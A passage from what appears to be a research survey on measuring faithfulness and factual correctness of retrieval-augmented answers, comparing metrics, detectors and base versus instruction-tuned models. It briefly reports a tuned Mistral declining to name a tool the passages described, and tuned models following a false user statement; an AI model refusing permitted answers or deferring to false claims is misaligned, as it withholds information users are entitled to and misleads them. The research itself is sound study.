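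Splitting a sentence into claims can also distort its meaning. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o with an example that splits a sentence about photosynthesis into claims, one of which is that photosynthesis "converts sunlight into glucose". A strict checker could reject that claim, because plants make glucose from carbon dioxide and water and use sunlight only for energy. The full sentence, which lists all three inputs together, is imprecise but would probably pass.

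Long answers often repeat themselves, and a scorer that works sentence by sentence may count each repetition. If an answer makes three supported claims and one unsupported claim, its faithfulness is 0.75. If it then restates the three supported claims in a closing summary, the score rises to 6/7, or about 0.86, although the summary adds no information. Fadeeva and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting the whole text into claims at once.

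Rewriting a claim to stand alone means replacing words like "it" with what they refer to, which may be several sentences back in a long answer. A wrong replacement can reverse the verdict. In one of Fadeeva's examples, the retrieved passages describe type 2 diabetes as a condition in which the body resists insulin or doesn't make enough of it. The model wrote this about type 1, which made the claim unsupported and false. If the rewriting step substituted the wrong type, it could introduce the same error into a claim that was accurate in the original answer, or hide the error by correcting it before the claim is checked.

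Many claims don't fit a yes-or-no check. For example, a model wrote that the best time to harvest chestnuts is the period of 10 to 30 days when most of them ripen. The source passage gives this ripening period but doesn't mention a best time to harvest, so it only partly supports the claim. AlignScore, a model that rates support from 0 to 1, gave the claim 0.61. More than 40% of the claims in Fadeeva's long answers scored between 0.1 and 0.9. People also find such claims difficult. Two annotators who labelled the same 100 claims agreed on support for 78 of them and on truth for 87.

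Automatic checks against outside evidence raise many false alarms when most claims are true. Fadeeva and colleagues compared verdicts from GPT-4o, which used web search, with human labels for 100 claims. GPT-4o labelled 20 claims false or unverifiable, but annotators judged 11 of them true. It also accepted six of the ten claims that annotators judged false. An evaluation that relied on these verdicts could report roughly the right number of problems but flag the wrong claims.

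Averaging gives every claim the same weight, so a false claim about a trivial detail lowers an answer's score as much as one about a dangerous dose of medicine. Llama 3B's long answers in this dataset contained about 23 claims each, so one false claim lowers the score by about four points. In a four-claim answer, it would lower the score by 25 points.

### When the lost points come from extra detail

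*RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025) provides clear evidence of the scoring effect, in which true extra detail lowers a correctness score. It uses 500 questions from each of three document collections, on army operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering. A language model wrote each question and its reference answer from a single chunk of at most 800 tokens. Nine models then answered the questions using ten retrieved chunks.

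The researchers measured faithfulness with Ragas. For correctness, they used GPT-4o-mini to rate from 0 to 1 how closely each answer matched the reference. The table averages the scores over the three collections.

| Model | Correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.85 | 0.93 |
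| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Every model scored 0.04 to 0.11 higher on faithfulness than on correctness in every collection. The size of the gap means little by itself, because one score is a share of claims and the other is a rating of similarity. Gao and colleagues had GPT-5 label GPT-4o-mini's answers to all 1,500 questions to find out why answers lost points for correctness. An answer could have several labels.

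| Label | What was wrong with the answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Over-specificity | More detail than the reference | 71.3% |
| Not extracted | The retrieved text had the information, but the answer did not | 13.0% |
| Under-specificity | Less detail than the reference | 10.1% |
| Context inconsistency | Conflict with the retrieved text | 8.3% |
| Factual fabrication | Invented content | 6.1% |
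| Missed top ranked | The retriever ranked the needed chunk too low | 5.7% |
| Factual contradiction | Conflict with known facts | 3.9% |
| Wrong format | Not in the form that the question required | 1.5% |
| Logical inconsistency | Faulty reasoning | 0.7% |
| Instruction inconsistency | Departure from the instructions | 0.1% |
| No failure | – | 18.7% |

Over-specificity was the most common label in each collection, at 58.4% for the army questions, 74.6% for engineering and 81.0% for cybersecurity. It accounted for the vast majority of problems in answers with a correctness score above 0.75 but below 1. As scores fell, answers more often had other faults too.

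Context inconsistency, fabrication and factual contradiction together affected at most 18.3% of the questions. So for at least 53% of all questions, GPT-5 labeled the answer over-specific but flagged none of these three errors. Those answers apparently lost points for accurate detail.

Gao and colleagues attribute the pattern to how they built the test. The model that wrote the reference saw one chunk and answered briefly, while the model under test saw ten chunks and tended to use everything relevant in them. The correctness prompt also penalizes added detail. The researchers tuned it on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning, and the final prompt includes some of these pairs as examples. One example gives a score of 0.6 to a response that adds which baseball executive made a statement and how he made it.

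These findings depend on GPT-5's labels, which the researchers checked by hand on only 30 questions. They found that GPT-5 identified all the correct reasons in that sample, but 30 questions are too few to rule out a substantial error rate, especially for rare labels such as fabrication. The 71.3% figure also applies only to GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest correctness score.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the small model Gemma 3 4B between one and ten chunks. Its correctness on the army questions rose from 0.79 with one chunk to 0.82 with four or five, then fell back to 0.79 with ten. They attribute the fall to irrelevant chunks distracting the model. Over-specific answers would produce the same fall, since more chunks contain more true details that the reference lacks.

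### Labelling each claim for support and for truth

Few datasets record both whether each claim is supported and whether it is true. Fadeeva and colleagues built one to test FRANQ, their method for estimating how likely a claim is to be true. They chose the 44 RAGTruth questions that had led models to hallucinate most and 32 technical questions, such as how solar power generates electricity. Four small models answered each question using three retrieved Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o labelled the claims using web search, and student annotators rechecked all those it marked false or unverifiable.

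| Model | True | False | Unverifiable | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B Instruct | 91.0% | 5.8% | 3.1% | 37.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 89.4% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 34.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4B Instruct | 88.8% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 44.7% | 54.5% |
| Falcon 3B Base | 91.4% | 6.0% | 2.6% | 38.2% | 61.5% |

The high unsupported share reflects the prompt, which instructed the models to take half their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge. The data therefore show how much of the added material was true, but not how often models add material without being asked.

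The paper gives separate totals for truth and support, which put bounds on the share of claims in each combination. For Llama 3B, 91.0% of claims were true and 62.6% were unsupported, so at least 53.6% were both true and unsupported.

| Combination, Llama 3B Instruct | Possible share of all claims |
|---|---|
| True and supported | 28.3–37.3% |
| True and unsupported | 53.6–62.6% |
| False and supported | 0–5.8% |
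| False and unsupported | 0–5.8% |

At least 86% of Llama 3B's unsupported claims were therefore true. The same calculation gives at least 79% for Gemma and 84% for Llama 8B. But in the older summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, most unsupported details were false. Some of the difference is due to the prompt, which invited the models to add general knowledge about familiar topics.

The labels may also overstate how many claims are true. The students rechecked only the claims that GPT-4o had not labeled true, so false claims that it had labeled true kept that label. In the sample of 100 Llama 3B claims with full human labels, 82 were true and 51 were unsupported, so at least 33 of the unsupported claims (65%) were true. True unsupported claims still outnumber false ones, but by less than the main labels suggest.

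Other figures in the paper suggest, though only roughly, that nearly all the false claims were unsupported and that the passages therefore rarely caused the errors. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a detector finds false claims, and for a detector no better than chance it roughly equals the share of claims that are false. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected the wording was to the model, performed at about chance level. It scored 0.056 on all of Llama 3B's test claims and 0.092 on the unsupported ones alone, so false claims were about 1.6 times as common among unsupported claims as among all claims. This is close to the ratio one would expect if nearly every false claim were unsupported.

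### How FRANQ estimates truth

FRANQ estimates the truth of supported and unsupported claims differently, because they can go wrong for different reasons. It combines the two estimates with a standard rule of probability:

- P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

AlignScore supplies the probability that the passages support the claim. For long answers, the estimate for a supported claim comes from the probability the model assigned to its words when it had the passages. For an unsupported claim, FRANQ removes the passages, runs the same words through the model again, and multiplies the new token probabilities. A low result means that the model would have been unlikely to write the claim from its parametric knowledge.

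These products are tiny for long claims and aren't realistic probabilities of truth. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore used labelled claims to fit a curve that converts each raw score into the proportion of true claims among those with that score. The curve never falls as the raw score rises. Their main method uses separate curves for supported and unsupported claims.

For example, the claim that RAM is a volatile memory technology is true, but the retrieved passages didn't include it, so AlignScore put its support at only 0.05. After conversion, the estimate was 0.78 if supported and 0.85 if unsupported. The combined estimate is 0.05 × 0.78 + 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.85. A faithfulness score would have marked the claim as a failure. The false claim about type 1 diabetes had almost the same support, 0.04, but its combined estimate was only 0.14.

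FRANQ usually beat the alternatives, but it is still weak at detecting false claims in long answers. Given one true and one false claim from Llama 3B, its best version rated the true claim as more likely to be true about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On short questions with one-claim answers, this rate averaged 80%.

In another experiment, Fadeeva and colleagues tested errors that come from the source by having GPT-4o insert plausible mistakes, such as wrong dates and places, into half the passages for the short questions. They then had each method reject the answers it rated least trustworthy and measured how much the remaining answers improved, on a scale where 0 is no better than random rejection and 1 is ideal. AlignScore scored −0.03, the model's token probabilities without the passages scored 0.41, and FRANQ scored 0.48. Using the model's own knowledge thus exposed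 some errors that comparing answers with the passages could not.

### High precision from saying little

Most faithfulness scores measure only the claims in an answer, so a model can score well by stating one safe fact and leaving out the rest. Measuring omissions requires a full list of the facts a good answer should include, and such a list rarely exists for open-ended questions.

Santillana built a benchmark from the timing data of 157 Formula 1 races. Fixed rules extract the checkable facts behind each decision, such as when a driver stopped, which tires the team fitted and where the driver finished. The model receives the data and explains the decision. Precision is the share of its claims that the data support, and recall is the share of the extracted facts that it states correctly. The results are for Portuguese.

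| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |

Grok 4.3 had the highest precision but covered fewer than half of the facts and had the lowest F1 score. Both margins were thin, as it led GPT-5.5 by 0.001 on precision and trailed Gemini by 0.009 on F1. The result for Claude is more convincing. Claude would have ranked last on precision alone, but it had by far the highest recall and made more than twice as many claims as most of the other models.

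The ranking also changed with the language. In English, Grok came first by F1, with a recall of 0.84, and Claude came second, with the highest precision, 0.897. Precision and F1 ranked the models differently in all three languages tested, and also when the models wrote weather forecasts from US government records. However, no model was consistently precise but incomplete.

Santillana tested whether recall was low because the models had not been asked for every fact. Santillana prompted five models in English to give every fact the data could support, and mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

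| Model | Recall, default prompt | Recall, prompt asking for every fact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |

Most of the fall in mean recall came from Grok. Without it, the mean would have gone from 0.55 to 0.52, almost no change. Precision stayed level for Grok and rose slightly for the other four models, although the paper mentions a loss of precision. The safest reading is that asking for complete answers did not reliably produce them.

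Grok stated a third as many of the facts when asked for all of them, which is strange, and a measurement fault could produce the same result. Santillana reports that his scoring at one point counted failed calls to the claim extractor as zero coverage, which reversed a ranking until he rescored the answers. He doesn't link that fault to Grok's result.

The study's other weaknesses include having a single author and no human judges. When GPT-5.5 independently judged 120 explanations, its ratings correlated only 0.55 with the automatic score. The list of facts is complete only for the types the rules cover. Small models that Santillana trained on template-written explanations reached F1 scores of about 0.98, mostly by reproducing the templates, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

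The value of recall also depends on the question. Someone who asks why a race decision was made presumably wants most of the relevant facts, so Claude's longer answers were useful. But the capital of Canada is a single fact, and an answer that added eleven more would be verbose even if the source supported them all.

### Labelling individual tokens

Token-level detectors are designed to identify which words in an answer to distrust, information that a score for the whole answer doesn't provide. Unlike K-Precision, they evaluate meaning in context, so they can accept a paraphrase and reject a number that appears in the source but refers to something else.

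The usual detector feeds the source, question and answer into a language model as one text, so the model's internal representation of each answer token also reflects the source. A small classifier converts that representation into a probability that the token is unsupported. Developers train the classifier on answers in which people have marked unsupported spans, using tokens inside the spans as positive examples and the rest as negative ones. In a new answer, the detector flags tokens whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into a span. In the Ottawa answer, it should flag only the population.

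In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) started from whole answers and worked back to tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a language model's internal state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Single features often correspond to recognisable concepts, much more so than single neurons do.

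The RAGLens detector runs the source and the answer through a language model and records the features at every answer token. For each feature, it keeps only the highest value in the answer. During training, the researchers selected the features that were most informative about whether annotators had found a hallucination, then fitted a model that adds up a separate contribution from each one. Because the contributions are added, users can see which features led to a verdict and at which tokens they were active.

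One feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to unsupported numbers and times. It was active on "at the age of 34" when the source gave no age, and on a release in August when the source gave no release date. Another feature responds to prominent words that the source supports, and it lowers the estimated risk.

Xiong and colleagues tested RAGLens on RAGTruth answers from Llama-2 7B and 13B. They report AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as riskier than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the methods used the same Llama-2 models.

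| Method | AUC, Llama-2 7B answers | AUC, Llama-2 13B answers |
|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| ReDeEP, another method that uses internal states | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Ragas | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| FActScore | 0.54 | 0.53 |

RAGLens classified answers as hallucinated or clean with 76% and 83% accuracy, giving the two classes equal weight. These figures are for whole answers and don't measure how often RAGLens marks the right words, which is harder. Ragas and FActScore scored low partly because both depend on the model that runs them, and Llama-2 is a weak judge.

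Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar material, so a detector's published accuracy can be a poor guide to its performance on a new kind of document. With Llama-2 7B as the underlying model, a version of RAGLens trained on RAGTruth's question-answering task had an AUC of 0.88 on that task but 0.66 on business descriptions. A version trained on AggreFact, a dataset of summaries, had an AUC of 0.53 on RAGTruth, barely above chance.

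Errors in the training labels also limit detectors. A detector that perfectly reproduced RAGTruth's original labels would flag Ottawa's correct population and miss the distortions that the annotators missed.

### Which metric answers which question

| Question | Suitable measure | What the measure can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source support the answer's claims? | Ragas faithfulness | Errors in the source, omitted facts |
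| Are the claims true? | FActScore or SAFE | Whether the claims came from the source |
| Does the answer contain the expected fact? | Recall against a reference answer | False additions |
| Does the answer match the reference and add nothing? | Claim F1, or RAGalyst's correctness rating | Whether the additions are true |
| Does the answer cover everything that matters? | Recall against a complete list of facts | Anything outside the list |
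| Which words lack support? | A token-level detector | Whether those words are false |

K-Precision is a cheap but rough substitute for the Ragas check on large samples.

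## Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions

Most of the human and automatic evaluations of answers compare one tuned model with another, so they can't show what tuning itself does. A more direct test gives the same questions to a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Because the two versions share an architecture and pretraining data, any systematic difference between their answers must come from the tuning or from how the researchers prompted each version.

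Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version doesn't reveal which part of tuning caused a difference between them. Developers seldom publish the intermediate model from between instruction tuning and preference training. Of the six families in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), only OLMo2 offers a release from every stage at the same size. For other families, researchers have to train the intermediate models themselves.

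Prompts are hard to control when comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Chat models are tuned on text in a fixed template, with special markers around the instructions and the user's message, while base models work best with text they can continue. Giving both versions the same prompt therefore tends to put one at a disadvantage. If each version gets the prompt that suits it, the prompt changes along with the weights, and either could explain a difference in the answers.

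### Answers from retrieved passages

*A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The test used 2,889 questions from Natural Questions and 11,313 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Each question came with one to ten retrieved Wikipedia passages. The models had to extract the answer from a passage, or reply "NO-RES" if no passage contained it. An answer counted as accurate if it contained any of the reference answers, so extra words did not in themselves lower the accuracy score.

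The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven passage counts that the researchers tried. Falcon's developers did not tune it with a fixed template.

| Model and question set | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 28.4 | 19.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 29.4 | 18.5 | 17.7 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 26.4 | 28.9 | 24.3 |
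| Falcon 7B, Natural Questions | 20.8 | 18.8 | – |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 60.1 | 42.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 57.6 | 20.1 | 33.6 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 61.3 | 55.5 | 53.2 |
| Falcon 7B, TriviaQA | 44.7 | 37.2 | – |

The base model had the higher average in every comparison except one. On Natural Questions, the tuned Mistral without its template scored higher than the base model once it had three or more passages, and with ten it scored 34.8% to the base model's 28.9%.

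Some of the losses have little to do with knowledge or faithfulness. Without its template, the tuned Llama 3 produced random text when given only a few passages. Its TriviaQA accuracy was 4.1% with one passage and 58.6% with ten, close to the base model's 65.1%. That pair's average gap of 37.5 points mostly reflects a prompt the tuned model couldn't handle.

### Cut-off answers and obedient refusals

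The researchers also cut off every answer to Natural Questions after 15 tokens. In one example, Llama 2 chat begins its reply with "Based on the provided documents, the answer is", which uses at least nine tokens and leaves about six for the answer. A long name might not fit, and a wordier opening could leave no room for the answer. With its template, Llama 2 chat never scored above 3.36% on Natural Questions, but it scored between 18% and 26% on TriviaQA, where the limit was 50 tokens. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the templated models' low accuracy to verbosity, which may come from tuning for conversation.

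They then tried a prompt that allowed 200 tokens, included a worked example and required the model to quote evidence for its answer. In a separate test, they kept the original limits but removed the instruction to reply "NO-RES". The next table shows the base model's lead over the tuned version without its template, in percentage points. A negative number means the tuned model scored higher.

| Model and question set | Original prompt | No "NO-RES" instruction | 200 tokens, with evidence |
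|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 9.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 10.9 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | −2.5 | −2.4 | 3.4 |
| Falcon 7B, Natural Questions | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 17.9 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 37.5 | 39.3 | 16.8 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 5.8 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Falcon 7B, TriviaQA | 7.5 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

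With a 200-token limit, the gaps for both Llama pairs shrank considerably, but the base models still did better in every comparison, including those with Mistral. Truncation therefore can't explain the whole difference. It may not explain all of the shrinkage either, because the worked example and the request for evidence changed along with the limit.

The middle column suggests another cause. For Llama 2, removing the "NO-RES" instruction closed more than half of the gap on both question sets, although the token limits stayed the same. The tuned Llama 3 even did better than its base model on Natural Questions when it had five or more passages. Much of the tuned Llama models' deficit on the original prompt thus came from following an instruction that their base versions mostly ignored.

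The rejection rates support this reading. When the single TriviaQA passage lacked the answer, the tuned Llama 2 correctly replied "NO-RES" 30.2% of the time, while the base model seldom did. The tuned Mistral with its template did so 43.0% of the time on Natural Questions. Models usually abstained less often when given more passages. Without its template, the tuned Llama 3 fell from 45.2% with five passages to 13.5% with eight. Falcon almost never abstained in either version. These rates cover only questions whose passages lacked the answer, so they don't show how often a model refused when the answer was there. In the one such case the paper gives, Mistral with its template declined to name a Microsoft tool that the passages described.

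This accuracy measure counts every correct refusal as a failure and a correct guess from parametric knowledge as a success. The single retrieved passage contained a reference answer for only 39.2% of the TriviaQA questions, yet the base Llama 2 answered 55.9% correctly. So for at least 16.7% of the questions, it gave a correct answer that was not in the passage, against its instructions. It scored 55.6% without any passages. A good part of the base models' advantage therefore consists of answers that are correct but unfaithful.

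The results with the template are poor evidence about tuning in general. The templated Llama 3 scored 0.7% on Natural Questions with ten passages and 200 tokens, but 27.8% with no passages. Relevant text and ample space for an answer should not cause such a drop, so some interaction between the prompt and the template probably caused the failure.

Even so, the base models stayed several points ahead under most conditions, so instruction tuning may have caused a real loss of knowledge or reading ability. The study can't separate the two. It also tested only small models from 2023 and 2024, compressed to 4 bits per weight.

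### Recall without a source

Removing the source and keeping answers short avoids most of these complications. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, did this for a competition in which models list facts from memory, such as the area of a lake or the stock exchanges where a company trades. They use "instruction tax" to mean the loss of recall that comes with tuning.

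They first asked each model for the areas of 100 places. They gave the base models a completion prompt that lists the areas of other places, in sentences like "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", and stops just before the number the model has to supply. They asked the tuned models both with this prompt and through the chat interface. They sampled each model 8 to 12 times per place and counted the most frequent answer as correct if it was within 5% of the reference. They also recorded how often at least one sample was correct.

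| Family | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Right answer ever appeared, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 0.880 | 0.590 | 0.580 | 0.95 / 0.69 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.720 | 0.370 | 0.320 | 0.84 / 0.47 |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.82 / 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.710 | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.90 / 0.87 |

Verbosity can't explain the results for gemma-3-27b, because the answer is a single number and the tuned model did no better in the chat format it was tuned for than with the completion prompt. Its scores suggest weaker recall of facts, a different problem from the long openings and refusals in the study by Cuconasu and colleagues.

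The size of the loss is less certain. With only 100 places, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two scores is roughly 0.12. The losses for the two Gemma 3 models are well outside that margin, but gemma-2-27b's measured loss of 0.08 is within it, so its true loss could be zero. Khalil and Mourad also reported each model's score with its best wording, which they chose using the same 100 places. This inflates all the scores slightly, especially for models that are sensitive to wording.

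The competition's own test was larger, with 475 questions on six kinds of fact. A system built on the base gemma-3-27b scored 0.684, and the researchers' best system for the tuned version, which worked through chat, scored 0.568. The score is an F1 that also gives full marks for an empty answer when no correct answer exists, as with the place of death of someone who is still alive. The base system scored higher on all six kinds, by 0.203 for areas and 0.156 for seating capacities but only 0.012 for the countries that border a given country. The gap seems to be larger for exact and obscure facts than for familiar ones.

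The two systems differed in method as well as weights. The base system took 64 to 256 samples per question and kept the answers that recurred, while the tuned system proposed candidates, checked them one by one and estimated the probability that each was right. When Khalil and Mourad ran the base system's method with the tuned weights, the loss was 0.085, about three-quarters of the original difference. It was also 0.085 for gemma-3-12b, but only 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.000 for gemma-2-27b. The gemma-2-27b model is about as large as gemma-3-27b and came from the same developer one generation earlier, so tuning evidently doesn't have to damage recall, and the loss depends on how the developers did it.

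### Lost facts or unlikely answers

Many right answers never appeared in the tuned gemma-3-27b's samples, and Khalil and Mourad conclude from this that the model "forgot" facts. That conclusion needs more than 8 to 12 samples. An answer with a 5% chance of appearing in any one sample would be missing from all 12 samples 54% of the time.

Tuning can also concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers without removing what it knows. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three pairs of base and tuned models on question answering. Tuning consistently made the models more confident in their answers but changed their accuracy little, and the explanations they sampled for those answers became more alike. If a model puts most of its probability on one wrong number, it will rarely produce the right one, even if some trace of it remains in the weights.

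Some evidence from models' internal states suggests that stored facts survive tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) had models judge simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. The researchers copied pieces of a model's internal state from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, and noted where this pushed the verdict towards "true". The results mapped where the model used the relevant knowledge. The maps for the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Internal states from the base model also almost always worked when copied into the tuned one, though the reverse often failed.

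These results favor the view that tuning makes some facts harder to retrieve but doesn't erase them. However, recognizing that Seattle is not in France is much easier than producing a lake's area to within 5%. The study also tested stored knowledge in Llama and Mistral models, not in the Gemma 3 models with the largest losses.

### Tests in which tuned models recalled more

In other comparisons without a source text, instruction tuning instead improved factual correctness. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asked models questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items, such as the awards a film won, and scored each list by F1. Tuning raised the score from 9.1% to 16.0% for Gemma 4 31B, from 8.6% to 13.4% for Qwen 3.5 35B, and from 4.9% to 8.3% for Qwen 3.5 9B.

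The form of the answer matters here too, but it favors the tuned models. The scoring program has to find the separate items in a list before a judge can check them. The base Gemma produced no list for 13.9% of the questions and an inconsistent layout for another 15.6%, compared with 2.0% and 0.7% for the tuned version. The base models did see five worked examples, while the tuned models had only instructions. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's results therefore show that tuned models are better at producing a usable list, but not necessarily that they know more. Tuning also doesn't always make answers longer, since 29.0% of the tuned Gemma's lists were too short, with fewer than three items, compared with 3.6% of the base model's.

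*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of statistics about real populations. All the models did poorly, but in every family the tuned version equalled or beat its base model. This included Gemma 3 27B, whose tuned version did much worse than its base model on Khalil and Mourad's questions about areas. So a large loss on one kind of fact doesn't imply a general loss of knowledge.

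### Measuring both standards in the same pair

No published study appears to have scored the same answers from base and tuned versions of a model for both faithfulness and factual correctness. Cuconasu and colleagues came close when they measured how often a model's answer appeared in the evidence it quoted. On Natural Questions with one passage, the rate was 50.1% for the tuned Mistral without its template and 36.7% for its base version. On TriviaQA with ten passages, the base version had the higher rate, at 68.0% compared with 58.6%. But the measure doesn't check whether the quotation came from the passages, and it doesn't count a supported answer if the model adds an introductory phrase.

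In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness with FaithDial, in which a model continues a conversation using a supplied piece of knowledge. They measured factual correctness separately with TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. The 37 models they used included base and instruction-tuned pairs from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, and they tested whether scores differed between the two versions.

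Tuning reduced hallucination on both sets according to the two metrics the researchers considered most reliable, a GPT-4 judge and a classifier called Critic. Two of the nine metrics showed no significant difference on FaithDial. These findings contradict any simple claim that tuning improves faithfulness but reduces correctness, or the reverse. Their practical importance is hard to judge, though, because the paper reports significance tests and plots but no table of how much each pair improved.

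The judge's instructions further complicate the comparison. The judge classified each answer as containing less than the reference material, the same, more, or something in conflict with it. Kulkarni and colleagues counted "more" as a hallucination, even if the answer was fully consistent with the reference material. If tuned models were more verbose, this rule understated their improvement. But base models often keep writing after they have answered, so the rule may have penalised them more. Some Gemma models also tended to decline to answer, which improved their scores from both the judge and Critic.

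*Listen to the Context* (2025) scored faithfulness and factuality together for answers to climate questions, but it tested only tuned models. Two of them, Llama 2 Chat and ClimateGPT, a model for climate topics, share a base model, and the sources supported very few of ClimateGPT's claims. The two models received their sources in different formats, so tuning may not be the only reason for the difference between them.

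In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned models on prompts where faithfulness conflicts with factual correctness. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as that London is the capital of France, and then asked about the fact. They used only facts that the model got right without the statement. Among the answers that agreed with either the statement or the fact, they measured the share that followed the statement. Most tuned models followed it less often than their base versions, or about equally often, but the tuned Qwen3-8B followed it 18.1% more.

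By the definitions used for source-based answers, most of these tuned models either became more correct and less faithful or changed little. However, a user's unsupported claim is a weaker source than a retrieved document, which is a good reason for a model to treat the two differently.

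## Training experiments on instruction data and preferences

Researchers train models themselves, changing one factor at a time, to find out which part of tuning makes answers less faithful or less accurate. These experiments are expensive, so most use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

### Instruction tuning after practice with sources

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained a base model, LLaMA-7B, to answer from a source, using Natural Questions, MS MARCO (whose answers are full sentences) and summaries of news articles. They then tuned it further on about 257,000 instructions with responses, drawn from public collections of chatbot conversations and written demonstrations. The source-based training answers averaged 6 tokens in Natural Questions, 23 in MS MARCO and 76 in the news summaries, while the instruction responses averaged 305.

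In extractive tasks, where the model copies a short answer from a passage, the researchers scored faithfulness as 1 if the answer appeared word for word in the source and 0 otherwise. In abstractive tasks, where the model writes its own sentences, they used a smaller language model to estimate how strongly the source supported each sentence. Every prompt included an instruction not to add new information.

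Training on the instruction data raised GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed open-ended instructions from 0.30 to 0.74, but faithfulness on the abstractive tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The researchers measured task performance by word overlap with the reference. This score fell only from 0.34 to 0.32, so it would not have revealed the loss of faithfulness on its own. On the extractive tasks, faithfulness and performance both fell relatively little.

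The model's answers also became longer, which alone could explain the loss of faithfulness. Wu and colleagues therefore separated answers no longer than the reference from answers more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, and more in the long answers, so length seems to explain only part of the loss. The split isn't a perfect control, because the model determined the length of its answers and may have written long ones to the questions it handled worst.

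Forgetting probably accounts for some of the drop from 0.82 to 0.55. To keep the two kinds of training separate, the researchers had removed source-based examples from the instruction data, so the model had no training on sources during the second stage. Neural networks commonly lose skills that later training doesn't exercise. Ordinary instruction data include some source-based tasks, so normal tuning may cause a smaller drop.

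In the reverse experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B (a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT) on the source-based tasks. This had the opposite effect, raising abstractive faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.82 and lowering the instruction-following score from 0.79 to 0.49. Shorter answers explain some of that fall. On one test set, the rating dropped by 36.8% overall, but by 22.0% among answers whose length had hardly changed.

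Vicuna's extractive faithfulness rose even more, from 0.10 to 0.92, but much of this increase comes from the scoring method, which requires the entire answer to appear in the source. "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" would score 0 against a source that reads "Ottawa is the capital city of Canada", even though the source fully supports the answer.

### Mixing the data and keeping the best answers

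The obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of data at once. Wu and colleagues did this with Vicuna, repeating examples from the smaller datasets so that each contributed equally. They then added a method of their own, RESET, which works as follows:

1. Take the model trained on the mixture and have it answer a random subset of the training prompts several times, with different settings for how freely it samples words.
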